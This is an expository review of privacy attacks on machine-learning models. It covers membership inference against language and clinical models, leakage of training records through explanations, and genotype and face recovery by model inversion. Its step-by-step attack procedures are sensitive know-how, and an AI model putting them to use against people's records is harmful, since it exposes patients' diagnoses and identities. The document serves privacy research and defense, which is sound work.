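Text is easier to identify as training data when a model has trained on it repeatedly. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained one small language model on a collection of web text once and another on half of that text twice, so both processed the same number of tokens. The membership inference attack LiRA had an AUC of 0.620 against the first and 0.744 against the second. With a larger model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

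### Membership inference from text alone

An attacker can test whether a passage was in the training data without getting the model to recite it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give the model the first half of a passage and ask for the rest 50 or 100 times. They then check how much of the true second half appears in the model's versions, counting only runs of several matching words. High overlap suggests the passage was in the training data.

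The best version of this attack had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 against three GPT-3.5 models on excerpts from 100 books, half of them famous and half published after 2023. Hallinan and colleagues also attacked Tülu, a family of open models, to identify the examples used in its fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The AUC was 0.73 to 0.86 on Tülu, and attacks that also used the model's probabilities did better, at 0.77 to 0.92.

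*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates the missing probabilities by asking a model for the next word of a passage many times and counting how often it gives the true one, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. If a model gives "seizures" after "the patient was admitted with" in 30 of 100 attempts, that word has a probability of about 30%. Repeating this for every word gives an estimate for the whole passage.

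Niu and colleagues then repeat the estimate twice, once with known training texts placed before the passage and once with texts known not to be in the training data. The difference between the two results is the main evidence of whether the passage was in the training data. They tested the method on 120 Wikipedia excerpts that they counted as members of the training data and 120 that they did not, with only ten attempts per word to save money. The AUC was 0.663 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 0.782 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.910 for GPT-5 Chat. At a 5% false-positive rate, which means wrongly flagging about six of the 120 non-members, the attack identified 22%, 37% and 67% of members, respectively.

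A company that withholds probabilities therefore makes the attacker send more queries, but he can still estimate much of what it withheld.

### Old articles and new ones

The numbers above depend on knowing which passages were in the training data. Companies rarely publish that, so many researchers have inferred it from dates. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members are Wikipedia excerpts from before 2017, and the non-members are excerpts from after 2023, too late for the models under test to have trained on them.

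However, a model can do better on old articles than on new ones without having seen either. If its training data ends in 2023, it will continue an article about a 2015 hurricane better than one about a 2024 election, because it has learned about the hurricane from other sources. An attack can then get a high score by telling old topics from new ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which never query the model, can beat published attacks on the same test sets.

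Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and built a harder test, which uses old versions of Wikipedia summaries as members and the latest versions of the same summaries as non-members. The table compares their attack's AUC on this test with its AUC on a set of unrelated old and new articles.

| Model | Unrelated old and new articles | Old and new versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
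| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Most of the attack's apparent success disappears against GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Part of the drop could have another cause, since a new version of an article may repeat sentences that the model saw in the old one. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that recent models such as GPT-4o resist membership inference better than older ones, but GPT-4o looks more exposed than GPT-3.5 on the unrelated articles.

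Dates may also have helped Niu and colleagues' method. Against Pythia, an open model, their estimate of a WikiMIA passage's probability had an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62 alone. Adding texts already known to be members or non-members raised it to about 0.85. Those texts came from the same test set, where members are old articles and non-members are new ones, so the comparison may partly detect a passage's period. When they swapped three of the seven texts in each group, the AUC fell to 0.49. However, they also report beating most rival text-only methods on a test set that doesn't separate members from non-members by date.

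In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish all the training data, so they could check which passages were in it (members) and which were not (non-members). They matched the two groups on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could, and removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. A classifier that used only the words in each passage, without the model, then did no better than chance at telling members from non-members.

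The best average AUC among 18 attacks was 0.68. Two attacks reached it, including one of the simplest, which compares how well the model predicts a passage with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. When Shi and colleagues undid the matching, scores moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down, so a badly built test can also make an attack look worse than it is.

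The more effective attacks worked much better on some types of text than on others, with an average AUC of 0.50 for academic papers, 0.62 for web pages and 0.88 for a set of school math problems. Repetition in the training data doesn't explain the difference, because the web pages appeared nine times each and the math problems six times. Solutions to another set of math problems appeared only 1.5 times on average, yet their AUC was 0.74.

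### The strongest attack on a language model

None of these attacks trains shadow models, because training even one copy of a large language model is very expensive. Hayes and colleagues tested whether the lack of shadow models was why the attacks were weak. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target.

LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed between 0.55 and 0.70 when models were trained on a typical amount of data in a single pass. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest model. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained every model on the same amount of data, larger models leaked more. Commercial models are far larger than any of these, so the results are only indirect evidence about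 them.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the passages LiRA ranked as most likely to be members were easy to extract. Of the top 1,000 for one model, 713 were members. The researchers then supplied the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated how likely the model was to produce the next 50. Even for the most exposed member, the probability was about one in 100,000 per attempt. A membership attack can thus succeed on a passage that nobody could realistically extract from the model.

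### Looking for a person instead of a passage

Tests for whether a passage was in the training data don't suit someone like Anna, who might be mentioned in a few scattered places and has no passage to test. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* instead tests whether a model has learned about a named person. The attacker supplies the name and 20 related names or facts, asks who the person is, and repeats the question with the clues reordered or some left out. If the answers agree closely, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data.

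The AUC reached 0.97 against OpenLLaMA, an open model with known training data, and 0.94 against the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data is not public. But every member in this test had a Wikipedia page. The researchers made the non-members by joining half of one person's name to half of another's and adding clues from unrelated pages. Qwen's output often described the clues as a random assortment.

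The attack may therefore have partly measured whether the clues belonged together. Anna's clues, such as her town, her employer and her sister's name, would fit together whether or not the model had processed a document about her. The test included no real people absent from the training data, so we can conclude little about private individuals from its AUC of 0.97.

### Models trained on medical records

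The evidence closest to Anna's situation comes from models trained on patient records. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) tested EHRMamba2, which continues a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records without names.

Given only a patient's age, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses poorly, with AUCs of 0.55 for infectious diseases, 0.62 for substance abuse and 0.60 for mental illness. Given the first 50 codes of the patient's record, its AUCs were 0.72 to 0.75. A membership attack showed no significant difference between patients in the training data and others.

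A longer record also gives a doctor more evidence, so the higher scores are not necessarily leakage. In one case the record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. In another, the record showed little except that a 48-year-old had a history of falls, yet the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. To separate medical knowledge from memory, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed only the patient's age. They treat a prediction that disappears after a small change as a sign of memorization. But it could also disappear because the model learned that the disease is common at certain ages, so comparing patients who were in the training data with similar patients who weren't would be a better check.

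*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about MIMIC-IV records, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that its developers had held back. An attack based on how well the model predicted each answer had an AUC of 0.539. At a 1% false-positive rate, it identified 1.5% of the training pairs, where guessing would identify 1%. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference. The attack used no shadow models, so a stronger attack might do better.

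A model trained on doctors' notes leaked far more. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors, with the names left in. They then prompted it with different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note.

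When given facts that an acquaintance might know, such as a patient's age, job and number of children, the model generated notes that matched the patient's real notes word for word, in runs of at least 30 tokens, for an average of 4.8% of their text. The model was no better at revealing diagnoses for patients in its training data than for similar patients outside it. Adding the patient's name and some of her medicines hardly changed that.

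The details on an appointment reminder had a much larger effect. When the prompt contained a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, 95.9% of the generated notes contained text copied from her records. On average, the copied text came from about three different notes, although the prompt described only one visit. The AUC for inferring whether a patient had had an abortion was 0.91, and for whether she had HIV it was 0.82. For patients who were not in the training data but were similar in age, sex and number of notes, the AUCs were about 0.62 and 0.50, and the difference is leakage from the training data.

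These scores cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which averaged about a third of the notes for each condition across all prompts. Among notes generated from the appointment details, every HIV disclosure was correct, as were 98% of abortion disclosures. However, about half of the test patients had each condition, and disclosures would be wrong more often in a group where few people do.

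Some of the copying was harmless. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and that 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

Private records can also contain repeated text. Doctors often paste text from one visit's note into the next, and over a third of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. The researchers also trained the model on the whole collection three times. The collection was small for a model of this size, at about 1 billion tokens. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would let the model store about 32 bits per token of the notes, minus whatever capacity its earlier training had used. A general-purpose model trained on trillions of tokens has a tiny fraction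 of that capacity per token.

Ronaghi and colleagues needed only prompts and the model's responses, so a hospital could not have stopped them by keeping such a model's parameters secret. Their experiment describes a bad case, because they chose only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses. They also tested the model without the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. That training might make the model less likely to reproduce notes, or more willing to answer questions about a patient. Removing names and dates before training would stop the appointment-reminder prompt from working. But software misses some identifying details in free text, and a patient's job, town and family can still identify her after her name is removed.

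## Do explanations reveal who was in the training data?

Hospitals that use opaque models will often want to give doctors explanations as well as predictions, because doctors may not trust a model they can't follow. Google, Microsoft and IBM all offer software that explains individual decisions. If a model's opacity protects the patients whose data trained it, these explanations could remove that protection.

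### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each feature's effect on one prediction. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how fast the prediction would change if the feature changed slightly. LIME and SHAP, two popular alternatives, need only the model's predictions. LIME makes many altered copies of a record and fits a small additive model to the predictions for them. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

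| Explanation | What it might show for Anna | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Her risk rises by 3 points per extra seizure | The parameters, or a few predictions per feature |
| LIME or SHAP | Her earlier seizures added 20 points to her risk | Many predictions and some reference records |
| Counterfactual | Without rhythmic discharges, she would be at low risk | Many predictions, and sometimes the training records |
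| Influential examples | The five earlier patients whose records most affected her prediction | The training records |
| Surrogate model | A decision tree that imitates the network for all patients | Predictions, usually for the training records |

The last column shows what limits the information each kind of explanation can leak. An attacker with enough queries and some similar records can compute LIME or SHAP values himself, so they reveal nothing he couldn't eventually work out from the predictions. Explanation software that uses the training records, however, can reveal details the model never stored.

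### With the explanation and without it

If an attack succeeds against a model that explains its decisions, the explanations may have had nothing to do with it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, nine of them on membership inference, and define the leakage from an explanation as a difference:

leakage = attack success with predictions and explanation − attack success with predictions alone

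To measure what explanations reveal, attacks with and without them must give the attacker the same other knowledge and the same number of queries. In one study in the review, Ezzeddine and colleagues attacked a model trained on EEG recordings. The attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactual explanations and 77% of the time with them. That 19-point gain is large, and it comes from the kind of data behind 2HELPS2B, but average accuracy doesn't show whether the attacker could be sure about any one patient.

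Many of the other studies added explanations while also changing the attack method, the number of queries or the attacker's data, so it is harder to tell how much of their gains came from the explanations.

### Gradients and confident predictions

Training makes a network confident about the records it was trained on, and when a network is confident, its output barely changes with small changes in the input. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) uses this to infer membership. The attacker asks for the gradient explanation of Anna's prediction, which has one number per feature, and calculates the variance of those numbers. If the variance is below some threshold, he concludes that her record was in the training data. He can set the threshold with shadow models, and three of them worked almost as well as knowing the best threshold in advance.

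The reason is clearest in a network that turns log-odds into a probability, p. The gradient of p is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p × (1 − p). In the earlier example of the likelihood-ratio attack, networks typically gave Anna a probability of 95% if they had trained on her record and 62% if they had not. The multiplier is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048 with her record and 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236 without it. If the log-odds respond equally strongly to her features either way, every number in her explanation is about five times smaller when her record was in the training data, and the variance is about 25 times smaller.

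However, an attacker who already has the probability can calculate the multiplier from it. This may be why Shokri, Strobel and Zick had no extra success when they combined the explanations with the predictions or the loss. By the test above, the explanations leaked nothing. The gradient is more useful if the service returns only a label and an explanation, because it partly makes up for the missing probability.

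The attack worked on shopping records and Texas hospital records. It did no better than guessing on census answers and another set of hospital records, both with few features, possibly because the networks trained on them had not overfitted. It also failed on photos, where the variance differs so much between images that it hides any effect of membership.

Attacks on LIME and on SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a record, never did better than guessing. Shokri, Strobel and Zick suspect this is because the altered copies both methods use look unlike any real record, and training does little to determine how a network responds to such inputs. If so, the explanations resist these attacks partly because they describe the network poorly.

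### Attributions as a guide to further queries

An attacker can also use an attribution to choose which queries to send next. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and colleagues that ranks the regions of an image by importance, alters the most or least important ones step by step, and records how the classifier's confidence falls. Confidence tends to fall differently for training images than for new ones.

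Liu and colleagues tested whether an attack could use explanations from seven attribution methods to tell which photos had been used to train a 100-class image classifier. The attack's AUC was between 0.915 and 0.931, and it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training photos at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But when they altered regions of the images without using any explanation, the attack still did much better than older ones, so part of the gain came from the extra queries. The seven methods work very differently yet gave almost the same AUC, which also suggests that the content of the explanations mattered less than the repeated queries.

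In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested how much explanations leak on their own by giving the attacker nothing else. Their attack trains one shadow model, computes explanations for images inside and outside its training set, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They tested 15 explanation methods on three sets of images. On photos in ten classes, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified between 1% and 45% of the training images, depending on the method. They conclude that explanation methods with default settings can leak up to 74.9% more than earlier work had reported.

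Several choices made these attacks look more effective than a typical attack would be. The researchers ran each attack with 20 random seeds and kept the best result. They also trained the shadow model on images from the target's training set, which an attacker would rarely have. When they trained it on different images, the share of members identified fell from 10.4% to 5.7% for SmoothGrad and from 10.3% to 4.6% for LIME, though it hardly changed for some other methods and rose for one.

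The choice of non-members matters most. In the membership game, members and non-members come from the same population. When Ben Hmida and colleagues first trained the attack this way, it identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of members with seven of the methods, compared with 0.1% for guessing. They got the much higher figures after switching to non-members from a different distribution. The attack may therefore have learned partly to tell one source of images from another, much as attacks on language models can learn to tell old articles from new ones.

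They also did not compare the results with those of an attack that uses only predictions. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of an image classifier's training examples from its predictions alone, so a similar figure from explanations doesn't show that releasing them added to the risk.

### The distance to a different decision

A counterfactual explanation shows a refused borrower how far she is from approval, and that distance can depend on whether her record was in the training data. Suppose Anna once defaulted on a loan and the bank trained its model on that record. Training tends to push the boundary between approval and refusal away from her, so she might need to reduce her debt by $3,000 to be approved, compared with $1,000 under a model trained without her record. An attacker can use shadow models to estimate her distance with and without her record in the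 training data, then compare the two as he would compare probabilities.

Pawelczyk and colleagues built this attack, which needs one query per person. The best result that Oksuz and colleagues report for it was on home-equity loan applications, where it had an AUC of 0.679 and identified 5.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. In several settings on census answers and diabetes records, it performed about as well as guessing. Its performance depended on the data, the model and the software that generated the counterfactuals.

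In a logistic regression, an applicant's distance from the decision boundary determines their predicted probability. Suppose each $1,000 of debt lowers an applicant's log-odds of repaying by 0.5, and the bank approves anyone with a probability of at least 50%. If the bank tells Anna that she needs $1,000 less debt to be approved, her log-odds are −0.5, which is a probability of 38%. A bank that hides its probabilities but offers exact counterfactuals therefore reveals the probabilities to anyone who knows the model's weights.

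Counterfactuals can also reveal the weights. Otto and colleagues, also in the review, showed that an attacker can recover a linear classifier exactly from a few well-chosen counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues rebuilt decision trees and random forests in a similar way. An owner who keeps an additive score or a tree secret but explains each refusal precisely is therefore, in effect, disclosing the model.

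### Explanations made of training records

Some explanations include training records, so an attacker doesn't have to infer who was in the data. Koh and Liang's method explains a prediction by estimating how much the error on that prediction would change if each training record were removed, then showing the records that matter most. A training record often has a large effect on the model's prediction for that same record, so an attacker can submit a person's record and check whether the explanation includes it. If it does, the attacker knows for certain that the person was in the training data.

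Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested whether explanations reveal who was in the training data, using logistic regressions trained on about 2,000 records each. When each explanation showed five training records, 21% of people in the census data and 63% of patients in the hospital data appeared in the explanations of the model's predictions about them. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital records, about four per training set, and all of them appeared in their own explanations.

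Belonging to a small group did not always increase the risk. Only 1% of people under 20 in the census data appeared in the explanations. Almost everyone in that age group had a low income, so the model could predict their incomes without relying on any one record.

The researchers also rebuilt training data without knowing any of it in advance:

1. The attacker queries an arbitrary input and receives the most influential record, along with its influence.
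2. He queries nearby inputs to learn how that record's influence varies, and works out for which inputs it is zero.
3. He queries one of those inputs. The first record now has no influence, so the explanation has to show a different one.
4. He repeats this, each time keeping the influence of all the records he has found at zero.

Each record the attacker finds uses up one dimension of the input, so he can find about as many records as there are features. For photos of dogs and fish, which the researchers described with 2,048 features each, he recovered 1,790 of 1,800 records. Of the 2,000 records, he recovered about 92 in the census data, which has 104 features, and 81 in the hospital data, which has 127. If he instead submitted each revealed record as the next query, he could typically reach a cluster of about 170 census records or 230 hospital records.

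The logistic regression for the hospital data had only 127 weights, one per feature, which is too few to reveal much about most individuals. Publishing the whole model would have been less risky than explaining a few dozen decisions in this way.

Training records can also leak through charts. An individual conditional expectation plot, or ICE plot, shows how a model's prediction would change for each person if one feature varied. Each line on the chart represents one person from the training data. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, showed how to recover the person's features from the lines. Suppose a hospital publishes ICE plots for a network with two features, and one patient's lines pass through these points:

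- **Seizures last week:** a risk of 22.0% for none, 31.4% for one, 47.3% for two and 64.2% for five.
- **Age:** a risk of 58.9% at 31, 64.2% at 48 and 71.5% at 70.

At the patient's true value, each line shows the model's actual prediction for her, because nothing about her has changed. Her two lines must therefore share that prediction. The only value they share is 64.2%, which occurs at five seizures on one line and at age 48 on the other, so she had five seizures and is 48. The attacker never needs to query the model, but he must know which lines belong to the same patient and have the exact values behind them, which a small printed chart would not give him.

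The attack recovered a large share of the training records for neural networks, few for random forests and none for decision trees. The trees had grown until each leaf held only one outcome, so they predicted either 0 or 1 and every line repeatedly passed through the same heights. The network gave nearly every person a slightly different prediction, which could be used to identify their record. In this experiment, the opaque model exposed people because its predictions were so precise. A points score with only eight possible totals would probably have protected them much as the trees did.

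Müssener and colleagues attacked seven kinds of explanation on census and heart-disease data, and how well they did depended on what each one showed:

- **Nearest neighbors:** this explanation shows the most similar training records. A member is her own nearest neighbor, so the attack inferred membership with 100% accuracy.
- **SHAP dependence plots:** these have one dot for each training record, showing a feature's value and its SHAP value. If Anna's values match a dot on every plot, she was almost certainly in the data. This was highly accurate for every model and dataset.
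- **Counterfactuals from real records:** some software picks its counterfactuals from the training data so that they look realistic. The attacker asks for Anna's counterfactual, then for the counterfactual of that record, and checks whether he gets Anna back. He was right more than 60% of the time in every test. He could also submit invented people and collect the real records that came back.
- **Partial dependence plots:** these show the average of all the ICE lines, but some also mark which values occur in the training data. If Anna's cholesterol level isn't marked, she wasn't in it. This worked on heart-disease records with many distinct measurements and was little or no better than guessing elsewhere.

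### Surrogates that leak more than the original

A hospital with an opaque network might publish a decision tree that imitates it, so that doctors can follow the general logic. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, tested whether such a surrogate leaks more about the training data than the network does. They used TREPAN, which grows a tree from the original training records and extra invented ones, all labeled by the opaque model. They ran three membership attacks on networks, random forests and their surrogates.

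In the most striking case, on bank customers, an attack found 25% of the members when aimed at the network and 72% when aimed at the surrogate, but its precision fell from 79% to 65%. For every 100 members tested, the attack on the network correctly identified 25 and wrongly flagged about 7 non-members, while the attack on the surrogate correctly identified 72 and wrongly flagged about 39.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how many non-members were in the test. The membership advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) rose from 0.18 to 0.33 if there were also 100, but fell from 0.12 to below zero if there were only 50. Naretto and colleagues' results tables list precision and recall (the share of members found), but not false-positive rates.

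The census data gives clearer evidence. An attacker who knew only the number of variables in the real data, and trained shadow models on random records, found 32% of members with 70% precision by attacking the network, and 76% with 78% precision by attacking its surrogate. In other settings the difference was small, and on one artificial dataset an attack found fewer members through the surrogate (83%) than through the network (90%).

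An attack can extract more about patients from a surrogate than from the network it imitates. TREPAN builds its tree from the training records as well as the network's answers to invented inputs, so patients can leave a second set of traces in the tree. If it used only those answers, the tree could not contain anything about patients that the network didn't. A small tree may also be easier to attack than a network, in which case some of the extra leakage was already in the network but the attack failed to find it.

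Oksuz and colleagues report that surrogates leak more when they overfit and when they have higher fidelity, meaning they agree with the original model more often. Suppose the network has memorized that Anna had seizures, although patients like her usually don't. A surrogate with five leaves would not capture this exception. A surrogate that has to agree with the network on nearly every patient needs a branch for it, and anyone can read that branch. Overfitting adds branches that fit the training records but reveal little about the network.

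A hospital can limit both problems by keeping the tree small and growing it from public or invented records. A five-leaf tree can hold only a few dozen bits. Once the hospital publishes the surrogate, query limits and monitoring can't protect it.

### What switching explanations off achieves

Oksuz and colleagues point out that an owner who stops returning explanations to prevent leakage blocks only one of several routes. An attacker can compute many explanations from predictions, obtain a report that the service wrote for someone else, or use a surrogate that the owner has published. People inside the organization may also have access to the training process.

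Computing an explanation takes little skill. To estimate the gradient for a record with 50 features, the attacker queries the record once, then changes each feature slightly in turn and queries it again, which takes 51 queries in total. LIME and SHAP were designed to work from predictions. In the review, Ma and colleagues used attributions they had computed themselves to attack classifiers that returned only labels, with at most 500 queries. They first selected the records that looked easiest to identify, so they were right about most of the people they identified as being in the training data but skipped many others.

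Switching off attributions does make attacks harder. Milli and colleagues copied a digit classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. Requiring a hundred times as many queries offers some protection, because an attacker can study a copy without being monitored. But the difference shrinks for larger networks, and a patient attacker can still copy the model.

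Switching off explanations that show training records has a much greater effect. An attacker couldn't get Koh and Liang's list of influential patients or the lines of an ICE plot from any number of ordinary queries, because the software builds them from records he doesn't have.

### Making explanations safer

The simplest change is to keep training records out of explanations. Software can generate realistic counterfactuals instead of using real people's records, and a hospital can publish the average curve from an ICE plot without the individual lines or the marks that show which values occurred.

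Ben Hmida and colleagues tried clipping extreme values in feature attributions, setting very small values to zero, and adding random noise. Where a method had adjustable settings, they searched for the combination that leaked least, for example by having SHAP divide an image into fewer, larger pieces. As an alternative, they left the explanations unchanged and retrained the classifier with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model. The table shows the percentage of training photos that their attack identified in a ten-class dataset, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

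| Explanation method | Default settings | Adjusted explanations | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LIME | 10.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SHAP | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ProtoDash (shows typical examples) | 14.9 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| Anchors (shows the parts of an image that settle the prediction) | 45.4 | 14.2 | 41.8 |

Across all methods and datasets, they report that the adjustments cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced the usefulness of the explanations by at most 3.3% on average. Unlike private training, the adjustments did not change the classifier's accuracy.

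The measure of usefulness is weak, though. An explanation scores better the less it changes when the input changes slightly, so a blank explanation would get a perfect score. Adding noise often improved the score, because an explanation that is already noisy responds less to small changes in the image. These scores don't show that a doctor would find the adjusted explanations as helpful as the originals.

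The researchers also chose the settings to defeat their own attack, and a different attack might still work. An attacker who can request many noisy explanations of the same prediction may be able to average out the noise.

The Anchors row casts further doubt on the attack. Differentially private training should make members and non-members harder to tell apart, but the attack still identified 41.8% of members. On photos in 100 classes, it identified 62% of members after private training, up from 43% before. The privacy settings were loose enough to allow this in theory, but it is also what one would expect if the attack was partly detecting where the images came from.

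A defense that covers only predictions leaves explanations exposed. MemGuard adds noise to a classifier's probabilities to disrupt membership attacks, but it doesn't alter the attributions, so Liu and colleagues' attack still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 with four attribution methods. An owner who adds noise to explanations but returns exact probabilities is still open to the likelihood-ratio attack.

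Limiting the number of queries helps against attacks that need thousands of them, but an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and the counterfactual attack on membership needs only one query per person. Differentially private training avoids this weakness because its guarantee covers any explanation computed only from the private model and public data, however many times an attacker asks for it. If an explanation also uses the training records, as one that lists influential examples does, the owner has to protect those records separately.

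## Can a model or its explanations reveal a person's hidden attributes?

Finding out whether Anna's record helped train a model is often only a step toward learning something else about her, such as a diagnosis or a gene she carries. An attacker can also try to infer such facts directly, through attribute inference or model inversion.

### Guessing a gene from a drug dose

Warfarin helps prevent strokes by reducing blood clotting. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Part of the difference comes from a gene called VKORC1, which has a common variant, G, and a less common one, A. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so a patient is G/G, A/G or A/A. An international consortium collected the records of thousands of warfarin patients and published a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose from genetic markers, age, height, weight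 and other details.

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) tests an attack in which someone who knows a patient's dose and background uses this kind of model in reverse to try to infer her genotype.

1. He enters Anna's details into the model three times, once with each genotype.
2. He compares each predicted dose with the dose she really takes. The closer the match, the more weight that genotype gets. The model's typical error, which developers often publish, tells him how much a mismatch should count.
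3. He multiplies each weight by the genotype's share of the population.
4. He picks the genotype with the highest result.

Suppose Anna takes 25 mg a week and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg. The fit in the table is e^(−gap² / (2 × 10²)), where gap is the difference between the predicted dose and her actual dose.

| Genotype | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit | Share × fit | Probability |
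|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 45 mg | 0.14 | 0.05 | 9% |
| A/G | 34% | 35 mg | 0.61 | 0.21 | 37% |
| A/A | 30% | 25 mg | 1.00 | 0.30 | 54% |

Using the model changes the attacker's guess from G/G, which had a 36% chance of being right, to A/A, which has a 54% chance. If he doesn't know Anna's weight, he repeats the calculation for every plausible weight and adds up the results, counting common weights more.

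Fredrikson and colleagues fitted the regression to 2,644 of the consortium's patients. The data was already public without names, so they used it as a stand-in for private records. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype was right for 36% of patients, and the attack was right for up to 58%. For a second gene, CYP2C9, guessing the most common form was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor a model trained specifically to predict the gene did any better.

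The attack uses only the model's predictions, so it would work just as well on a neural network. Withholding the formula doesn't stop the attack if outsiders can query the model, because an attacker who knows everything else about Anna needs only three queries. A more accurate model may increase the risk. Earlier research found that models with more predictive power are more vulnerable to attribute inference, according to *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025). An opaque model would have offered little in this case anyway, since linear regression predicted warfarin doses at least as well as more complex methods.

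### Recovering a face from a name

In 2015, Fredrikson and other researchers applied model inversion to face recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Warning Signs* (2019) prints one of the recovered faces beside a real photo of the same person from the training data. The attacker had only the person's name and access to a system that returned a confidence score for whether a photo showed that person.

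Such an attacker can start with a blank image, change the pixels slightly, and keep the changes that raise the system's confidence that the image shows Anna. After many repetitions, the image moves closer to whatever the system associates with her name. Rounding the confidence scores makes this harder because it hides the small changes in the scores that guide the attacker.

Inverting a hospital's network produces only a typical high-risk EEG, not any one patient's. In a face recognition network, each class is a single person, so inversion can reveal that person's face. The network's complexity doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only has to adjust an input to raise the network's score for that class.

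### The objection that this is ordinary prediction

A face recognition system has a class for Anna only because somebody trained it on her photos. The warfarin model works on any patient, including people whose records the consortium never had. If the attack is equally accurate for those outside patients, it seems to reveal nothing about the consortium's patients in particular.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, responded to such attacks in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful* (listed in Honaker, Vadhan and Zhang's *CS208 Spring 2022 Annotated Bibliography*). Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, cite him for the view that drawing conclusions about people from general patterns is science and should not count as a privacy threat.

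*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about the US census. It replies to a paper by Kenny and colleagues, who had predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with census data that the Census Bureau had protected with differential privacy as with the older version, and Kenny and colleagues doubted that the new method protected everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues concluded the opposite, because predictions that stay accurate under differential privacy must rest on patterns shared by many people and not on any one person's answers. For example, a voter who moves across the country may get a different prediction even though her census answers haven't changed.

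*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) traces the mistake to comparing what an attacker knows before a release with what he knows afterward, which is the Dalenius desideratum again. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, a longer version of Yeom and colleagues' study of overfitting, uses a different comparison:

attribute advantage = success on people in the training data − success on people in general

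Fredrikson and colleagues' attack on VKORC1 was 3 percentage points more accurate for the training patients than for 853 patients the model had not been trained on. For CYP2C9, the difference was 1.5 points. When they repeated the experiment with 100 other ways of dividing the patients, the training patients were still easier to predict on average. The model therefore leaked some information about its training patients, but roughly 19 of the 22 points the attacker gained on VKORC1 came from a general link between the gene and the dose.

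The extra risk to patients in the training data depends partly on how strongly the hidden attribute affects the prediction. Suppose a gene has two equally common versions, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 mg for these patients and 10 mg for everyone else. The attacker picks whichever version gives the closer prediction.

| Effect of the gene on the dose | Correct for training patients | Correct for others | Difference |
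|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 54% | 52% | 2 points |
| 10 mg | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 100 mg | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

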